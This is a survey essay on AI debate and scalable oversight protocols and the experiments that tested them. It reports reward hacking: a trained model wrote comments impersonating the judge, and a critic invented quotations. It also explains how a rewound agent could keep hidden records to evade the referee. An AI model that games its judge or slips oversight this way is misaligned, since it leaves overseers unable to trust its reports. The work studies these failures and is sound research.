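Questions that depend on earlier answers are harder to check, because the referee must also confirm that the program would have asked them. The second protocol works backwards through the levels of questions. The prover sends a checksum for each level at the start, which stops it from using slightly different lists at different levels. With *d* levels, the number of checks is about *σd*/*ε*, ignoring logarithmic factors. Five levels would therefore take a multiple of 5,000 checks.

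### The errors a liar would choose

Robustness to errors in 1% of judgements is stricter than it sounds, because a liar chooses where the errors go. Suppose the caffeine review screens 5,000 studies and keeps 20. To be 1%-robust, its conclusion would have to survive any 50 wrong judgements. A liar could use 20 of them to exclude every sound study and the other 30 to let in flawed ones.

Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Voting protects against occasional honest mistakes, but it can make a result more sensitive to a liar's false answers. Reversing the review's conclusion might take 20 false answers out of 5,000, or 0.4%. With three raters per study, it would take two false answers for each of those 20, which is 40 out of 15,000, or 0.27%, so the referee would need more checks.

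Redundancy works better when concentrated on the most important questions. Suppose one question decides the outcome and 999 others hardly matter. If 999 raters answer the decisive question and one rater answers each of the others, a liar must falsify 500 of the 1,998 answers, or 25%.

A contract cannot benefit in this way, because any one clause can make it unacceptable. If one clause is bad, a single false answer makes the contract look acceptable, and spot checks will probably miss that answer. Yet a contract is the first example in *How to Avoid Debate*. Chen, Kalai and Xi leave open which realistic tasks are robust and how to formalise adding redundancy.

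### Oracles with algebraic structure

In the other case, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial over a finite field (a number system such as the integers modulo 101), and the computation doesn't need to be robust. Two different low-degree polynomials can agree at only a few points, so nobody can change one answer without changing most of the others.

The prover encodes all the program's questions in one polynomial, *G*, and all the answers in another, *F*. It commits to both and proves that the program produces the claimed output with these questions and answers. The referee then picks a random point *u*, gets *G*(*u*) and *F*(*u*) from the prover, and asks the oracle whether *F*(*u*) is the right answer to the question *G*(*u*).

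One question to the oracle is enough. If the program asks a million questions and the oracle has degree 100, a false *F* can agree with the correct polynomial at 10^8 points at most. In a field of 2^128 elements, the chance of picking one of them is about 3 in 10^31.

But *G*(*u*) is almost never a question that the program asked. Like study (37, 80), it is a point in the field, and Chen, Kalai and Xi assume that the oracle can answer there. People cannot answer such a query, but a database can, because a standard method extends any table of bits to a low-degree polynomial. However, calculating the polynomial's value at a random point generally requires every entry in the table, so the single query takes little computation only if someone the referee trusts can answer it quickly. Chen, Kalai and Xi describe the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model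 could learn.

### Rewinding the prover

A referee who controls the computer that runs an AI model can save the model's state and return to it later. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this to replace the hash tree. The prover works out its list of questions and answers but doesn't send it. For each entry the referee wants to read, the referee restores the prover to the moment when the list was complete and asks for that entry. The prover has no memory of the referee's other requests, so it cannot adapt its answer to them. The separate copies in Barnes and Christiano's cross-examination serve the same purpose, but rewinding doesn't need a rival to choose the questions.

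For robust computations, the number of questions to the oracle is proportional to 1/*ε*, even if later questions depend on earlier answers. The guarantee holds against provers with unlimited computing power and needs no cryptography. Guan and colleagues consider this an advantage because AI may undermine common cryptographic assumptions. They cite recent AI-discovered results that were still under review when they wrote. If correct, these results would together give a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography.

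The experiments tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a classifier that predicts the digit from six pixels of an image, and it was right for 59.4% of random selections. The program ran the classifier on many selections and checked whether a majority of the predictions matched a proposed digit. As the number of selections rose from 256 to about 67 million, the referee's median number of questions stayed between 74 and 80, with an error probability below one in a trillion. For the largest programs, the prover took about 60 times as long as running the program directly.

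The protocol needed few questions because these programs were robust to wrong answers. Guan and colleagues selected 50 images on which the classifier's guesses were not too evenly split, so the typical output would stay the same even if about 30% of the answers were wrong. At 1% robustness, their formula would require about 2,800 questions. They also note that the referee could have estimated a majority without a prover by sampling about as many guesses itself. The experiment therefore shows that the protocol runs and that its resource use grows as expected, but not that it helps with a task for which the referee needs a prover.

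Rewinding also fails if the prover can store information somewhere the referee does not restore. An AI agent that can write to outside files or send messages could leave itself a record of earlier questions.

### An honest rival or a tolerant computation

The table compares the protocols for a computation that is robust to 1% errors, where robustness matters.

| Protocol | Questions to the oracle | Main assumptions |
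|---|---|---|
| Debate with a full transcript | 1 | An honest rival who can find a false step |
| One prover with a hash tree | 200 per run | Robustness, and cryptography the prover cannot break |
| One prover of unlimited power | A multiple of 1,000 per level of questions | Robustness |
| One prover that the referee can rewind | A multiple of 100 per run | Robustness, and no memory outside the saved state |
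| One prover with an algebraic oracle | 1 | An oracle that can answer at any point in the field, and secure cryptography |

For fragile computations that rely on human judgement, debate is the only option in the table. It works if the rival can repeat the computation and is willing to report errors. For robust computations, one prover is enough, and adding a rival mainly reduces the number of questions people must answer. Even in the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob only calculates how fragile Alice's argument is and then picks sub-claims at random. A referee with enough computing power could do both without him.

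Robustness is a safer assumption than honesty in one respect, because it concerns the program and its data rather than a model's motives, but it can be just as hard to confirm. Whether changing a few answers would change the majority depends on answers that the referee hasn't seen. Bob's test in the protocol of Li and colleagues rejects fragile arguments, but the single-prover theorems assume robustness. A referee who is wrong about it may accept a false result even when every spot check passes.

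All the single-prover protocols also require the referee to know which program the prover should run. Chen, Kalai and Xi leave open how to verify a task for which people have no procedure, not even one that they would be too slow to carry out.

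## Experiments with AI models as debaters and judges

The theorems assume that debaters play well and that a judge reliably checks the last step. Real models and judges may not meet these assumptions, so researchers have also run experiments, first with an image classifier as the judge and later with language models and people. Debate helped some judges a lot and others not at all. Most of the experiments used games with looser rules than the theorems describe, so their results do not test the proofs.

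### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

In 2018, Irving and colleagues built a debate game from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Both debaters see the image, but the judge doesn't. One debater names the true digit and the other a false one. They take turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge has four or six. They choose which pixels to reveal but can't alter them. The judge is a small neural network that learned beforehand to recognise digits from a few random pixels. It gives each of the ten digits a score, and the debater whose digit scores higher wins.

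| Pixels | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins if the liar need not commit | Honest wins if the liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to a digit in advance made a large difference. The honest debater then only has to make the true digit look more likely than the one the liar named. Without a commitment, the judge picks from all ten digits, and any wrong guess counts as a win for the liar. The honest debater has to rule out nine digits with two or three pixels, and the liar can change its plan after each pixel. Servers in refereed delegation use hashes to commit to their states for a similar reason.

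Even with commitment, the rules favoured the liar, which tried all nine false digits on each image and won if any of them succeeded. Most successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this is because the debaters could reveal only inked pixels. An honest debater could not show the judge an empty spot where an 8 would have a line.

The game tests whether honesty wins when both sides play almost perfectly in front of a judge that makes mistakes. The debaters weren't trained. Before each move, they searched through 10,000 possible continuations and evaluated them with the judge's own scores, so the game doesn't test whether models can learn to play that well. A comparison with random pixels also doesn't show how much the opponent contributed. A more informative baseline would have been a single player that picks all the pixels to support its own claim.

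### Stories the judge has not read

As in the digit game, the debaters in the first experiments with language models could see something the judge couldn't. Many of these experiments used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The debaters had the whole text, and the judge saw only the passages they quoted. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

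According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped judges when skilled people debated but not when GPT-4 did. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate also helped with language models on both sides, and that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate.

A weak baseline may have made debate look more effective than it is. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the AI judge in an earlier comparison had believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If a consultant defends the wrong answer in half of all cases, such a judge can be right at most 60% of the time.

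The follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), therefore used a judge trained to give well-calibrated probabilities. Its debaters were versions of a Llama model trained by debating themselves. Samuel Arnesen's team measured each version's skill by how often it beat the others, and found that the judge became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled. According to Michael, none of the consultancy baselines showed a significant improvement of this kind.

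*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) reports a similar trend with the models' weights left unchanged. Debating prompts competed in tournaments over 15 generations, and the more successful ones survived. Their average Elo rating, a measure of strength borrowed from chess, rose by 100 to 150 points in the first five generations. A player with a lead of that size wins roughly two games out of three. Prompts with higher ratings also led to more accurate verdicts on test questions, although the tournaments rewarded only winning.

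These two results are relevant to the assumption that debaters play optimally. If the truth has an advantage, that advantage should grow as the debaters improve, and it did over the range tested. But the range was narrow, and *Optimizing for Persuasion* calls this "relatively weak evidence" about optimal play.

Hidden text also makes the judge's task easier in one respect, because a genuine quotation can settle a question about a story, much as a revealed pixel can settle a question about an image. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can read the passage, so some of the benefit must come from having debaters find the relevant lines. That is useful, but we can infer little from it about whether debate helps a judge who has all the evidence and can't follow the reasoning.

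### Hard problems in full view

Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave weak model judges problems in mathematics, coding and logic, with no information hidden from them. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller than on tasks where information was hidden, and debate didn't consistently beat a judge answering alone.

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, tested how much stronger a system can be than its overseer and still be overseen successfully. They used Elo ratings to measure the gap in ability in four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for backdoors in code, and a war game. For a given gap, oversight succeeded most often in debate. In every game, success became less likely as the overseen system grew stronger. The 2018 theorem has no such decline, since its polynomial-time referee can judge debaters of unlimited power. The experiment suggests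 that this result doesn't automatically carry over to real judges.

In May 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* looked more closely at which judges benefit from debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had one model, the proposer, solve a problem and argue for its answer. A second copy of the same model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The judge saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, but not the test cases or solution that the researchers used to mark the answer. The consultancy setup was the same, except that it had no critic.

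The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from example grids. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, the average of a score for recognising correct answers and a score for recognising wrong ones, so a judge who approves everything does badly.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Change from consultancy to debate, in points |
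|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | +14.0 |

Debate clearly helped three of the five pairs. The first gain shrinks to 7.3 points with a simpler judging prompt, because that prompt strengthens the consultancy baseline. In the pairs that benefited, judges approved fewer wrong answers and rejected correct ones about as often as before. In training, approving fewer wrong answers is more valuable than rejecting fewer correct ones, because approving a wrong answer rewards the model for bad reasoning.

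Elasky and colleagues give two conditions for debate to help: the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the two pairs that didn't benefit. When the gpt-oss judge saw only the proposer's side, it did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts, compared with 31% after a debate. It had started to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. A referee in an exact dispute can't make this mistake, because the rules require it to carry out the disputed step itself.

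In a post they rewrote in June, Elasky and colleagues described the result differently and linked it to a threshold in the judge's ability. The code results fit that account, since only the strongest of the three judges benefited. The May paper found that raw ability did not predict the outcome, and both puzzle judges benefited although they could solve few of the puzzles. However, the puzzles are much harder than the programming tasks, so the solve rates aren't comparable. Five pairs are too few to tell which explanation is right.

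A single critique produced the entire gain, which is awkward for the theory. In the pairs that benefited, removing all later speeches left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. In the theorems, debate gets its power from extra rounds, because each one narrows the dispute. Here the judge seems to have benefited from a good second opinion, without any narrowing. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not work as well on the programming tasks, so the second opinion had to be an independent check.

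### Assigned and chosen sides

The studies disagree partly because their debaters got their positions in different ways. In the digit game and most of the QuALITY experiments, the researchers told one debater to defend a falsehood. In the May 2026 study, the proposer defended its own answer and the critic was free to agree.

Assigning sides is closer to the guarantees of completeness and soundness, which require the truth to win against an opponent who will say anything. It also makes consultancy look worse, because the consultant must often argue for an answer it would reject. Letting models choose their sides gives a fairer baseline and resembles the training game that Irving and colleagues proposed, in which nobody has to lie. But it mostly tests whether a critic catches honest mistakes, so a judge could do well and still lose to a model that set out to deceive it.

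### People and models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) again assigned the debaters their sides in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known topics in science and technology, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life. Each spoke three times, in at most 100 words. The 507 human participants in the five experiments knew less than the debaters, but no text was hidden from them. About half started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed.

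The study tests the assumption that a judge's answer depends only on the question and the evidence. Irving and colleagues had worried in 2018 that people would favour whatever they already believed. Participants chose between a true and a false statement before and after the debate, so guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, where participants questioned a single model, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

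The difference is less impressive than it looks. The debate group's accuracy started ten points below the consultancy group's and finished nine points above it. With about 100 people in each experiment, a nine-point gap could easily be due to chance. People who had read a debate between much stronger models were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

Model judges started from a very different position. The table gives their accuracy when Carro and colleagues gave them no beliefs to hold.

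| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. Most of the models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate could fix few mistakes but introduce many. The smallest model in the table did worst, falling to about the level of guessing.

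To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues also instructed model judges to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. Overall accuracy then started near 50%. Debate raised it to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 60.9% for GPT-4o, but had no significant effect on the other three large models. Among judges with a false belief, accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and fell from 16.7% to 5.6% for GPT-5.2. These figures are hard to interpret because a model that keeps a false belief may be following its instructions rather than failing to follow the debate.

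The paper's title is therefore too strong. Some weaker models did correct their judgements, and the people and the models were not in comparable situations. The paper does show that results from one kind of judge don't carry over to another. A developer who tests debate with human judges and then uses a cheaper model as the judge in training would need to test debate with that model too.

Combining several judges helped people more than it helped models. When groups of participants voted, with more weight given to confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate did not raise their accuracy further. The accuracy of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when they had to reach a consensus. Panels of seven judges drawn from five models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. Copies of one model are likely to share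 mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

Human judges were also more accurate when they reported at least 85% confidence after a debate, with 75% of those judgements correct compared with 61.3% overall. Relying only on these judgements would mean discarding just under three quarters of the total.

### Rewarding models for winning

All the theorems concern debaters that have already learned to play well, so testing them requires training debaters, as Irving and colleagues intended. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026) reports a large experiment of this kind at Google DeepMind. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to play both proposer and critic on competition mathematics. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. It received the problem, the proposed solution and the critique,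 but not the correct answer or the debaters' private reasoning.

In the debate and baseline runs, the researchers used correct answers only to measure progress. The baseline model was rewarded for convincing the same judge without a critic, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between the baseline and that model.

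The gain of two percentage points is small. The stability matters more because, on tasks without known answers, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there. The baseline model learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The model did not learn to impersonate them when a critic was present.

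In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 50 to 150 words. They think that without such restrictions, debate training probably leads to exploiting the judge by default. They also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the proposer reply made the weakened judge more reliable.

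The original prompt had told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but it learned to object anyway because it received more reward when the proposer lost. The proposer also learned to ignore the researchers' instructions to give wrong answers. It solved the problems instead, because correct answers were easier to defend.

One supplementary test bears directly on completeness. The researchers rewarded a critic for bringing the judge to the right verdict, using the correct answers to calculate the reward without showing them to the critic. The critic learned slowly, but in a separate run it had no trouble learning to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, so the difficulty lay in convincing the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent or too hard to change.

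The rules of the game may have contributed. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, but a critic who exposes a false step has not shown that the answer is wrong, since flawed reasoning can still produce the right number. The judge may then have to solve the problem itself, which debate is meant to avoid. By contrast, in the 2023 transcript protocol, one false step is enough to decide the debate.

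In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment tried a cheaper way to study training. For each of 28 questions, the group generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. It then selected the solutions that did best with a weaker judge. Selecting from a larger sample imitates longer training without changing any weights.

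On programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's rating alone lowered accuracy. With a critic added, selection raised accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised it further. On formal proofs, rebuttals lowered accuracy. In all three subjects, choosing the most effective critiques worked no better than using ordinary ones, within the margin of error.

This seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's finding that debate with a fixed outside critic did no better than the baseline. The two methods put very different amounts of pressure on the proposer. A proposer trained for many steps has time to discover what a fixed critic overlooks, but selecting the best of 20 samples may not find those gaps. Arcadia Alignment similarly suggests that a better critic may matter only once the proposer has started to exploit the existing one.

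Another way to keep a critic honest is to check its criticism, which makes inventing an error risky. Li and colleagues point out that this method has already been used in large-scale training for mathematical reasoning. In work by Shao and colleagues (2025), one model criticises a proof and another criticises the critique. Irving and colleagues had described the same progression in 2018, from judging answers to judging flaws in answers and then flaws in those flaws. This training is a practical method related to debate, but it isn't one of the protocols with a proved guarantee.

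### The games in the theorems

In the recursive protocols, the debaters narrow their disagreement until the judge has to rule on one small claim. In most of these experiments, the language-model judges instead read the whole exchange and ruled on the original answer. Anthropic (2023) chose this format for an early debate-training project. Its debates had no tree of sub-claims, and the judge did not have to focus on a single point. Anthropic expected this format to be less brittle, but also to make some questions extremely resource-intensive to resolve and perhaps others impossible.

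Experiments in which the judge weighs complete arguments can show whether an opponent is useful, but not whether the debaters would miss one error hidden in a long argument, or whether stable arguments are common.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models on prover-estimator debate itself. They used questions from QuALITY, and the estimator could read the passage. The prover and estimator started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The prover split a claim into sub-claims, the estimator gave each a probability, and the prover chose one to continue with. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge at the end.

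The models learned very little. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from a run with a three-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims were barely related to the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to one half nearly every time. Using a model with eight billion parameters didn't help, and training it for 120 rounds took four days.

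Guan and Hou found that small models with little training couldn't play the game. Their measurements don't support their further conclusions that the failure is structural, because incentives that were good in theory did not become something the models could learn, and that the agents found ways to exploit the estimator. The prover barely changed from its starting point, so it can't have learned to exploit anything, and they say that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. They didn't test arguments with hidden flaws, which the protocol was designed to deal with.

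Their game also differed from the one Brown-Cohen and colleagues published, because the prover only chose a sub-claim and did not say in which direction the estimator was wrong. Guan and Hou trained their estimator to match the judge models' verdicts on individual sub-claims, whereas the theorem only requires probabilities whose errors the prover can't detect. For future work, they suggest first training the estimator alone, on sub-claims that software can check, and adding hidden flaws only once both sides learn reliably.

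The protocol of Li and colleagues may be easier to try, because Bob only does a calculation and then makes a random choice, which needs no training. An experiment could also check how often Alice loses. If she defends a false claim about a majority of papers by saying that two thirds support it, she should lose at least a quarter of the debates that end after one split. If she loses far fewer, either the judge is misreading the papers or a majority of papers was the wrong test of the claim.

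## Which conditions of exact disputes AI debate can meet

A client who hires competing servers relies on six conditions. AI debate has a substitute for each, but some are much better than others.

| Condition | In an exact dispute | In AI debate | How well the substitute works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed program | The client supplies the code and the input | A plan that people could follow, or just the question | Well for planned procedures, poorly for open questions |
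| Determinism | Every honest run passes through the same states | Debaters state how many raters would say yes | Partly, and it takes many human answers |
| Binding commitment | Hashes of the states | Written claims and saved copies of the model | Well |
| Locatable error | The honest server compares states with its own run | The opponent knows the subject | Only for some arguments |
| Mechanical check | The referee executes one instruction | A person or model judges one statement | Poorly, unless software can decide |
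| One honest party | Servers from unconnected companies | Training that rewards winning | Unproven |

### Programs, raters and commitments

In the caffeine review, the researcher's plan serves as the program, and the debaters can dispute whether a step followed it. There is no such plan for deciding whether to interview Eve. The debaters can split that question into parts, but they need a rule for combining the answers. When counting primes, the rule is addition, so correct counts for both halves guarantee a correct total, but nobody has a rule for how far a good reference makes up for a two-year gap in a CV. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other attack any part of the summary. They expect this to work perfectly if a simple operation such as addition combines the evidence, but are unsure about other cases.

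People are also not deterministic. Honest servers can disagree because their processors add numbers in different orders, and Arun and colleagues solved this by fixing the order, but nobody can fix a rater's state of mind this way. The 2023 protocol allows for raters who disagree with one another, but not for a rater whose answer depends on what the debaters have just said. A partial remedy is to put the disputed question to new raters, in fixed wording, without showing them the debate. The question then has to make sense on its own, which is difficult. In a dispute over the average of a million survey answers, for example, the debaters have to halve the set of answers about 20 times, each time describing a subset in terms the judge understands.

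Commitment is the condition that AI debate meets best. A debater commits to sentences, which are less exact than the bits a server commits to with a hash. But fresh copies of the model can settle what an ambiguous sentence meant.

Locating the error is harder, because a debater may know that a conclusion is false without having an equivalent of a server's own correct run to compare with. The 2025 and 2026 protocols don't require Bob to find the error, but they help an honest Alice only if her argument tolerates small errors.

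### When the last step is a judgement

Executing an instruction has one right result, but judging whether a study has a clear flaw can go wrong even if the debaters have narrowed the dispute perfectly.

Suppose each judge is wrong on 5% of questions. If five judges vote and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three judges are, which happens about 0.1% of the time. But if a common misconception makes all of them wrong on the same 5% of questions, the vote is still wrong 5% of the time, no matter how many judges share the misconception.

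These figures apply to questions picked at random, but a dishonest debater can influence which question the judge gets. In the dispute over the column of numbers, machine B could choose where the referee would find its error, but this didn't help because the referee could do every addition equally well. Alice can likewise choose which step of her argument to falsify, and an honest Bob has to attack that step. Suppose she has 20 places to put the error, and each has an independent 5% chance of leading to a question that judges get wrong. The chance that at least one place leads to such a question is 64%. With 100 places, it is above 99%. She still has to find that place, but training on judges' verdicts could teach her where it is.

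In the 2018 digit game, for example, the judge's errors on random pixels were spread over many digits, while the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, calculate what a fallible judge can guarantee. In their setup, a person questions one language model about a fixed claim, without a rival model. Three numbers describe each round:

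- *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly.
- *c* is the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly.
- *a* is the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer.

A false claim passes the round with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*), and a true claim passes with probability at least *a* × *c*. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails. If every check passes, the person multiplies the false-claim bounds from all the rounds so far and accepts the claim once the product falls to a chosen limit, such as 5%. The chance of ever accepting a false claim is then at most that limit, whatever the model outputs.

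Each extra check makes the person less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one. In one example, *q* is 20%, and *c* starts at 98.5% and falls slightly with every check as the person tires. Using 2 to 11 checks guarantees that the person accepts a false claim at most 10% of the time and rejects a true one at most 20% of the time. One check is too few to guarantee the first limit, and 12 are too many to guarantee the second.

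For some tasks, no number of checks is enough to reliably accept true claims and reject false ones. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, which means that 100 requirements must all hold. The organiser checks one requirement at random in each round and does 90% of the checks correctly. If there is one conflict, each round is guaranteed only a 0.9% chance of exposing it, so the organiser must require 332 passed checks to keep the chance of accepting the schedule below 5%. The guaranteed chance that a true claim passes all 332 checks is 0.9^332, which is practically zero.

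An honest rival, Bob, would change this calculation by pointing to the two sessions that clash. Then *q* would be zero, one check would be enough, and the chance of a wrong verdict would be at most 1 − *c*. This bound depends on how reliable the judge is on that one question, which Alice has helped to choose.

Zhang and colleagues require *c* to hold at every point in every possible dialogue, including those in which the model answers accurately but presents its answers in a way that makes them harder to check. A success rate averaged over people or tasks is therefore not enough, and they leave measuring a suitable value for human judges to future studies. In their simulations with language models, the results depended heavily on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5, questioning the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 without any prescribed checks, accepted 15% of Sonnet's wrong first answers to a set of graduate-level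 science questions. On the harder *Humanity's Last Exam*, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and only 25% of the right ones.

The organiser can limit steering by writing out the full list of requirements before the dialogue begins. In each round, the organiser tosses a coin to decide whether to draw a requirement at random or follow up on something the model said. The guarantee depends only on the random draws, so the model cannot weaken it by leading the conversation elsewhere. This method needs about twice as many rounds.

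### Lemma 23.8

Even a single narrow question may be about something the judge doesn't understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says the proof's first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition.

They continue until they reach a statement about functors, a kind of map between mathematical structures. Both accept that the "free functor" from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice still denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can see that Alice has contradicted herself, and rules for Bob. Alice can't then switch to another complaint, because she had said that Lemma 23.8 was the first mistake.

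The judge relies on logic instead of understanding, which works only if each word keeps the same meaning throughout the argument. When mathematicians call left adjoints unique, they mean that any two are equivalent, not that only one exists. A debater could use one sense of "unique" in a premise and the other in the conclusion, as the dishonest side did with "iceberg" in the physics debates. A judge from outside the field would notice only if the opponent pointed out the switch.

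Irving and colleagues expect their example to leave readers uneasy. They don't know how good people are at checking statements full of unfamiliar words, or whether a debater could slip in a flaw that its opponent misses. If judges turn out not to be good enough, debates that end in an honest admission of ignorance would be acceptable, but debates won by lying could be disastrous.

### Proof checkers as referees

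In mathematics, software can take over the last step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues used for their 2023 theorem, a core program called the kernel does the checking. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that a proof's author has to write out every step, however trivial.

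A proof checker doesn't need an opponent to point to the false step, because it is fast enough to read the entire transcript. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that a new checker verifies all of Lean's main mathematical library in about 100 seconds.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a proof even longer than the one Irving and colleagues imagined. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, and its original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In 24 days, dozens of AI agents directed by Axiom's staff produced a Lean version with 43.1 million lines. They found 34 noteworthy places where the published record needed correction. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized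 in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say they found an issue in a published argument for this theorem and used a different argument. The issue was a real counterpart to Lemma 23.8, and Lean's kernel could check the new argument, so no one had to persuade a judge who knew no group theory.

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice this quickly, but the statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to none of the infinite families. In November 2026, the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have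 checked those definitions carefully. The best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom had proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false.

That evidence is weaker if someone has made the statement too easy to prove. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated it by replacing the equality with a subtraction that can't go below zero. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfied the condition for every even number from 6 up, and all six checkers accepted the proof.

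A formal proof may also differ from the written one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written version. In such a case, checking the formal proof establishes the theorem but not the written argument.

Checkers can also have bugs that let invalid proofs pass. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) describes how Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, written with AI help, of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about number sequences. It passed Lean's kernel because of one bug and an older version of an independent checker because of another. The invalid part was in a place the kernel didn't inspect, and had a form that the other checker accepted. So even independent machine referees don't always catch a carefully chosen error.

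Software is easier to repair than human judgement, though. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug report. Lean now comes with several extra checkers, and one of them has a computer-checked proof of its consistency. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A misconception that most people share can't be fixed that quickly. Also, nobody can yet write "this contract is fair" in a form that Lean could check.

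### Where honesty comes from

A client can hire servers from unconnected companies, so that one company's reason to cheat doesn't apply to the others. AI debaters are usually two copies of one model, so they are evenly matched but probably share any reason to deceive the judge. Servers don't need equal ability because they only have to run the agreed program, but a debater may need to be as capable as its opponent to refute a clever lie.

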